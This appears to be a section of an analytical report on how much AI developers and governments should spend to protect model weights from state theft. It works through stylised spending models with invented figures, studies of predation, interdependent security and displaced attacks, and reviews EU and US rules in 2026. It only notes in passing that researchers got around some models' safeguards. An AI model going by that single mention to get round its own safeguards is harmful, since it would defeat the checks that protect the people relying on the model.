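Whether a $6.25 billion budget is too high, too low or right depends on k. When k is 0.2, the defender should spend more than three times as much, which would reduce its total cost from about $28 billion to $20 billion. When k is 1, $6.25 billion is the best budget, although a theft is likely. In that case, measures that lower k, such as limits on outgoing data, would help the defender more than a larger budget.

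Changes in the share over time can also mislead. If a developer doubles its computing budget and keeps its security budget the same, the share falls by nearly half, even if the weights are as well protected as before.

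## Why might a company spend less than its government would want, and what could close the gap?

A company deciding how much to spend on protecting model weights compares the cost of security with its own possible loss from theft. Its government also counts the loss of a national lead and the harm a thief could do to other people. The two can therefore want very different security budgets, even if neither makes a mistake.

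In the main example below, the company spends about $0.6 billion and loses the weights three times out of four, while its government would want it to spend $10 billion and prevent the theft. All the dollar figures in the examples come from invented values, and other values can widen the gap or close it.

### One theft, two losses

Suppose again that the weights are worth $100 billion to the company, and that k (attack effectiveness multiplied by the predator's gain share) is 0.1. A foreign agency that used a stolen copy in secret would take few customers, so let the company's loss share λ be 0.05, a loss of $5 billion. The government also counts $45 billion of harm to everyone else, so its λ is 0.5.

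Under the spending rule adapted earlier, deterrence is worth buying only for a defender whose λ is at least 2k, which is 0.2 here. The company's λ is lower, so it does best by spending λ²V / (4k), or $0.625 billion. Theft then succeeds with probability 1 − λ/(2k), or 75 percent, and the company's spending and expected loss total about $4.4 billion. Deterrence would cost it $10 billion, twice what it could lose in a theft.

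The company's choice has an expected cost to the country as a whole of about $38 billion, made up of $0.625 billion in spending and a 75 percent chance of losing $50 billion. Deterrence would reduce that cost to $10 billion. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the gap changes with the company's loss share and k when the government's λ is 0.5.

| Company's λ | k | Company spends | Chance of theft | Government would want | Chance of theft |
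|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 75% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 90% | 25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 95% | 12.5 | 50% |

In the third row, the government still counts a loss two and a half times as large as the company's, but the gap disappears because both already pay for full deterrence. The gap also disappears in the fourth row, where theft is cheap to deter. In the last row, even the government accepts some theft, but it would want 100 times the company's budget because spending below the deterrence level rises with the square of λ.

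A government can set a target without an exact figure for the national loss, because with k at 0.1, any λ above 0.2 leads to the same $10 billion. Knowing whether the company's own λ is 0.05 or 0.2 matters much more. A company that mainly fears theft by a commercial rival may need no government encouragement.

### Guarding alone and guarding together

Companies may also spend too little because their protection partly benefits other companies. This is one reason the social cost of predation in Grossman's *Producers and Predators* depends on whether people guard individually or collectively.

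*Make us a king* (Grossman 2002) presents a simple model in which everyone has the same resources and chooses either to produce or to take from producers. When producers decide individually how much to spend on guarding, the number of predators per producer and the ratio of guarding to production both equal θ, as in Grossman's model of inventors and pirates. If θ is 1 and everyone has 100 units, half the people become predators, producers spend half their resources on guarding, and everyone consumes 25 units.

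A state that makes everyone guard very slightly more than this deters all the predators, and consumption doubles to almost 50. Producers acting on their own can't achieve this, because they would cut their guarding as soon as predators became rare. Grossman calls deterrence a public good, since producers who don't contribute to it benefit as much as those who do.

A single AI developer may be able to deter an agency from stealing that developer's weights. But a state also decides whether to train people and build tools for stealing AI models in general, and it can use both against many developers. A developer that makes this investment less attractive also protects its competitors, without being paid for it.

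The state in Grossman's model may tax producers to enrich a ruling elite. It then demands more guarding than producers would choose for themselves, because heavily taxed producers are more tempted to become predators. When θ is 1, his formulas give each producer about 12 units, half of what they would have with no state. Everyone is better off with such a state only when θ is above about 3. A government that asks AI companies for more security may likewise be serving its own interests as well as the public's, so its λ needs as much scrutiny as a company's.

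### When one company's weakness exposes another

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study cases in which a firm can protect itself and still suffer from someone else's carelessness. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. It can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

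In their numerical example there are two airlines, an explosion costs 1,000, and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of an explosion from its own bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10 percent chance that a bomb arrives from that airline.

If the other airline screens, screening lowers an airline's expected loss by 200, which is more than the 185 it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening lowers the expected loss from 280 to 100, a saving of 180, which is slightly less than the cost. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, and each bears an expected loss of 280. Screening is worth less when the other airline doesn't screen because a bomb in a transferred bag could destroy the plane anyway, in which case the airline's own screening would have saved nothing.

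Model weights have the same property. Once a copy has leaked through a cloud provider or another partner, the developer's own protection can no longer keep the weights secret. In both of the leaks that RAND counted, the companies had already shared their models with outsiders. The hackers who took the F-35 designs also went through less secure contractors.

The problem is worse on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers and ten connected computers, Kunreuther and Heal's formula puts the benefit of protecting one machine at only about 77 when the other nine are unprotected. That benefit approaches zero as the network grows.

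A small fine can correct this kind of underspending. In the two-airline example, a fine of slightly more than 5 is enough to make both airlines screen, and each ends up 95 better off. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could achieve the same result by letting members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. AI developers could similarly refuse to place weights with suppliers that fail an agreed test. The gap in the first table, however, arises because companies don't pay for harm to outsiders, and an agreement among companies wouldn't change that.

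### When thieves move to an easier target

Visible protection can also send a thief to another target, as in the work by Bose and Konrad mentioned earlier. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a burglar chooses at random among identical houses. If one owner puts up a sign announcing an alarm, the risk to every other house rises. Hidden protection lowers the risk to others. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ayres and Levitt's study of LoJack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars. In high-crime areas, an extra device brought society up to 15 times what it cost, but car owners received less than a tenth of the benefit. People therefore have reason to buy too many visible alarms and too few hidden trackers.

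*Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets* (Lee, 2013) models an attacker who looks for the weakest of several targets. Each target tries to spend slightly more than the others, so no fixed level of spending is stable and the targets vary theirs unpredictably. Attacks become rarer than they would be if the targets coordinated, but the targets spend more than is in their own interest.

Suppose two AI companies are each like the one in the main example, their models are equally good, and a foreign state wants only one copy and attacks whichever company has spent less on security. Under the spending rule, neither company will spend more than about $4.4 billion, because at that level of spending it would be no worse off as the target.

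In equilibrium, each company picks a budget between $0.6 billion and $4.4 billion. The average is about $3.1 billion, and a theft succeeds about half the time. If the two companies agreed on their budgets to save money, each would spend less than $0.2 billion, and a theft would succeed 88 percent of the time. The government therefore gains from their rivalry, but it would still want each to spend $10 billion.

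One of Lee's remedies is a binding contract to share the losses from an attack. He shows that it can overcome the rivalry between targets, as long as they can verify who the victim was. Such a contract may suit targets that bear all the losses themselves, but two AI companies could use it to cut their security budgets while most of the harm from a theft fell on other people. A government that encourages developers to cooperate on security should therefore want them to share warnings and standards, but be wary of agreements that limit what each one spends.

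### What each remedy changes

Each policy for closing the gap changes a different term in the spending rule. The table shows how large each change would have to be, on its own, for the company in the main example to choose to deter the predator. Where the split of k matters, the assumed values are θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Required security standard | Fortification (h) | Protection worth $10 billion |
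| Grant for meeting the standard, or fine for missing it | Company's reward for raising h | At least $5.6 billion |
| Subsidy on each dollar of security | Price of h | 75% of the cost |
| Liability for harm to others | Company's λ | A loss of $20 billion instead of $5 billion |
| Counter-intelligence | Price of each unit of attack | Four times as high |
| Punishment for each attempt | Fixed cost of attacking | An expected penalty of about $2.3 billion |
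| Chip export controls | Predator's γ | A fall from 0.2 to 0.05 |

A required standard is the most direct remedy, but it raises the company's total cost from $4.4 billion to $10 billion. A grant has to cover the $5.6 billion difference. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a fine of the same size gives a firm the same incentive as a grant, but the government doesn't have to fund it and a firm that complies never pays it.

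Paying 75 percent of the company's security spending would cost the government $7.5 billion, more than the grant. The extra money would make the company better off without making the weights safer.

Government help that doesn't depend on the company's own spending can replace that spending. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by Orszag and Stiglitz showing this for fire protection. If the government gave the company in the example $0.6 billion of free protection, the company would cut its own security spending almost to zero and the weights would be no safer. If the government provided $5 billion, the chance of theft would fall to 29 percent and the company would spend nothing.

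Liability doesn't have to cover all the harm, because the company chooses deterrence once it expects to pay $15 billion of the $45 billion that falls on others. But a thief who copies a file may leave no trace, and a victim of a later attack would have to show which company's model the attacker used. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators of the Lockerbie bombing took many months to establish which bag had destroyed the plane and where it came from. If courts could trace only one theft in ten to the company, they would have to charge it $150 billion for each theft they traced, which is more than the weights are worth.

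Punishing attempts works differently from raising the price of attack. Under the rule, the predator's best expected profit is γV(1 − p)², where p is the chance that the weights stay safe. At the company's preferred spending, p is 0.25 and the predator expects to gain about $11 billion. Suppose each attempt carried an expected penalty of $5 billion. The company could then deter the predator by raising p to 0.5, where the predator's expected profit before the penalty is also $5 billion. That would cost the company $2.5 billion, less than the $4.4 billion cost of tolerating theft, so it would choose to spend the money.

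It is hard to make a state expect such a penalty. If investigators identify the culprit in one attempt out of five, the punishment has to cost the state $25 billion for the expected penalty to be $5 billion. The threat of arrest can deter a criminal or an employee, but governments have long tolerated a lot of spying on each other, and sanctions that large would also harm the country imposing them.

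Export controls on chips don't depend on catching the thief, because they make a stolen copy less useful however the thief obtained it. If γ fell to 0.05, deterrence would cost $2.5 billion and the company would pay for it without being asked. But if a chip shortage raises γ instead, as it may for a state that can't train its own model, export controls widen the gap, and the government must also ask for more protection.

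A government can also make each security dollar more effective, which lowers θ. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that companies can't defend against states on their own. It proposes that intelligence agencies quickly warn developers about attempts to steal their models, and that one federal agency take charge of helping the industry, much as the Department of Energy helps electricity companies. Intelligence agencies may already be watching the attackers, so a warning could cost the government little and save a developer a great deal.

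### Security duties in European law

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and for the models' physical infrastructure. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, including American developers.

In the spending rule, this is a required level of h, but "adequate" doesn't specify which attackers the protection has to stop. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that a code of practice gives detailed guidance on how developers can meet the duties and demands extensive cybersecurity measures. Developers can choose whether to follow the code, but they must meet the duty. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have enough technical expertise and money to supervise the newest systems, and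 argue that leaving so much to the companies' discretion could weaken the rules. A company with a λ of 0.05 will tend to choose the least expensive reading of "adequate" that its regulator allows.

### American rules at the end of 2026

Federal law in the United States relies mostly on guidance and purchasing. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year uses both (Public Law 119-60; Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Lawfare reports that Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it buys, which will become requirements in the relevant contracts. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states.

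The contract rules work like a grant for meeting a standard, since a company that falls short loses the business. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section gives suppliers a market incentive to protect against model theft. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes that officials have to weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits. The strength of the incentive depends on how much the contracts are worth. In the main example, a developer would give up defence work that earned it less than $5.6 billion rather than pay for full deterrence.

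According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a June 2026 executive order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department took a firmer step that month, sending a letter that required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. A licence rule controls whom a company may deliberately send a model to, but it does little to prevent theft.

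Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish how they deal with serious risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer. The Act lets each company choose its level of protection. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the $5.6 billion fine in the table. It may still help by exposing a company that promises little or breaks its promises, if customers and investors care.

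Several bills would go further, but they were still proposals in late November 2026:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives its penalties as up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Over a year, that is $0.7 billion or $7.3 billion, so only the higher rate is on the scale that the example calls for, and the bill isn't mainly about theft.
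- The American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. It would tell the government more about what a thief could gain, but the reviews would examine dangerous abilities, according to MeriTalk's account, and not the locks on the weights.
- A Senate bill, S. 4656, published by the U.S. Congress, lists the theft of model weights among the incidents it covers at companies that supply advanced models to the Defense Department.
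- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care. That comes closest to the liability remedy, since a company that breached the duty might have to pay for harm to others.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on advanced models, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Rules on chip exports may change sooner. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a bipartisan push to tighten them in the year-end defence bill.

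So none of these federal measures yet requires a developer without defence contracts to protect its weights to a set level. If the gap in the main example resembles the real one, American policy has mostly tried to lower γ and let the companies choose h.

### Could better protection make things worse?

In the examples so far, the government has gained whenever thefts became rarer. Some critics doubt this. *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security at AI companies could speed up a dangerous race. Few would invest in training models if anyone could steal them, because nobody would profit. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very capable system could dominate the rest, which would be a strong reason to hurry. The post notes that this argument leaves out misuse by thieves, a risk that favours more security.

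The paper also treats it as a puzzle that investors had put $40 billion into OpenAI although states could probably steal its models. The difference between γ and λ could explain this. In the main example, the company expects theft three times out of four, but theft and security together cost it only $4.4 billion of the $100 billion its weights are worth. Investors who expect to keep more than 95 percent of the value have little reason to stay away. By the same reasoning, better protection would add little to a company's incentive to race. It would add more to a government's incentive, because governments have much more to gain from keeping a lead to themselves.

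A longer lead may also frighten the country that is behind. The AI system might be useful in a war, even though the fortifications protecting it are not themselves a threat. A rival that can't steal the model may turn to sabotage, as the losing side often turned to force in the role-playing games described earlier.

The spending rule leaves out the possibility that deterring theft could make sabotage more likely. In the main example, deterring theft saves the country about $28 billion. If successful sabotage would cost $200 billion, those savings disappear once deterrence makes it 14 percentage points more likely. A government that pays for strong protection against theft therefore also needs to protect its data centres against sabotage, and has a reason to reassure its rival about how it will use the lead.

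*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses the history of the atomic bomb to set out both sides of the case. It describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a race is most dangerous when the competitors are hostile, know about each other's projects, and are close to level. A leader that is well ahead has time to work on safety. Theft causes resentment, spreads knowledge and reduces the lead, so in this model it raises the danger in all three ways.

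Using a more detailed model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that hostility always increases the risk, but that a close race can sometimes be safer than an uneven one. A hostile competitor that is far behind may think it can only win by neglecting safety, while one that is nearly level can compete without taking such risks. Better protection for the leader's weights would then make the follower more reckless. According to the essay, the hostility caused by spying matters more than this effect, though it doesn't measure either.

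The Soviet case gives that judgement some support, and suggests that a theft that narrows the gap between two rivals doesn't necessarily calm them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a design that spies had stolen from the United States. The historian David Holloway thought that it would otherwise have had one by 1951 or 1952. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948, but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that his new weapons would keep the Americans out. The essay suggests that without espionage the Korean War might have come later or not at all, and that the discovery of a Soviet spy in 1946 reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

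In a comment on the essay, a reader raises a weakness in the argument that a secure lead leaves room for caution. A leader can slow down safely only if it knows it is ahead. If both sides keep their secrets perfectly, each may hurry because it assumes the other is at least level. A secure lead over a foreign state also doesn't reduce competition at home. A developer that is a year ahead of China but a month ahead of another American company has only a month to spare. Security makes caution possible, but a government that wants developers to be cautious would have to ask for that separately.

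Secrecy can also hide dangers from the people who might correct them, because outside researchers can't find faults in a model they aren't allowed to study. The essay cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who found that systems of nuclear secrecy tend to expand and are hard to remove. Brundage's worry that strict rules could drive researchers abroad has a precedent. During the Cold War, the United States deported the engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

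This objection is stronger against guarding research methods than against guarding weights. A developer can secure the weights and still let outside testers query the model, publish what they find, and tell the government what the model can do. The hardest case is research on how a model works inside, which needs access to the weights. Outside specialists could do that work in the developer's secure rooms, though fewer could take part.
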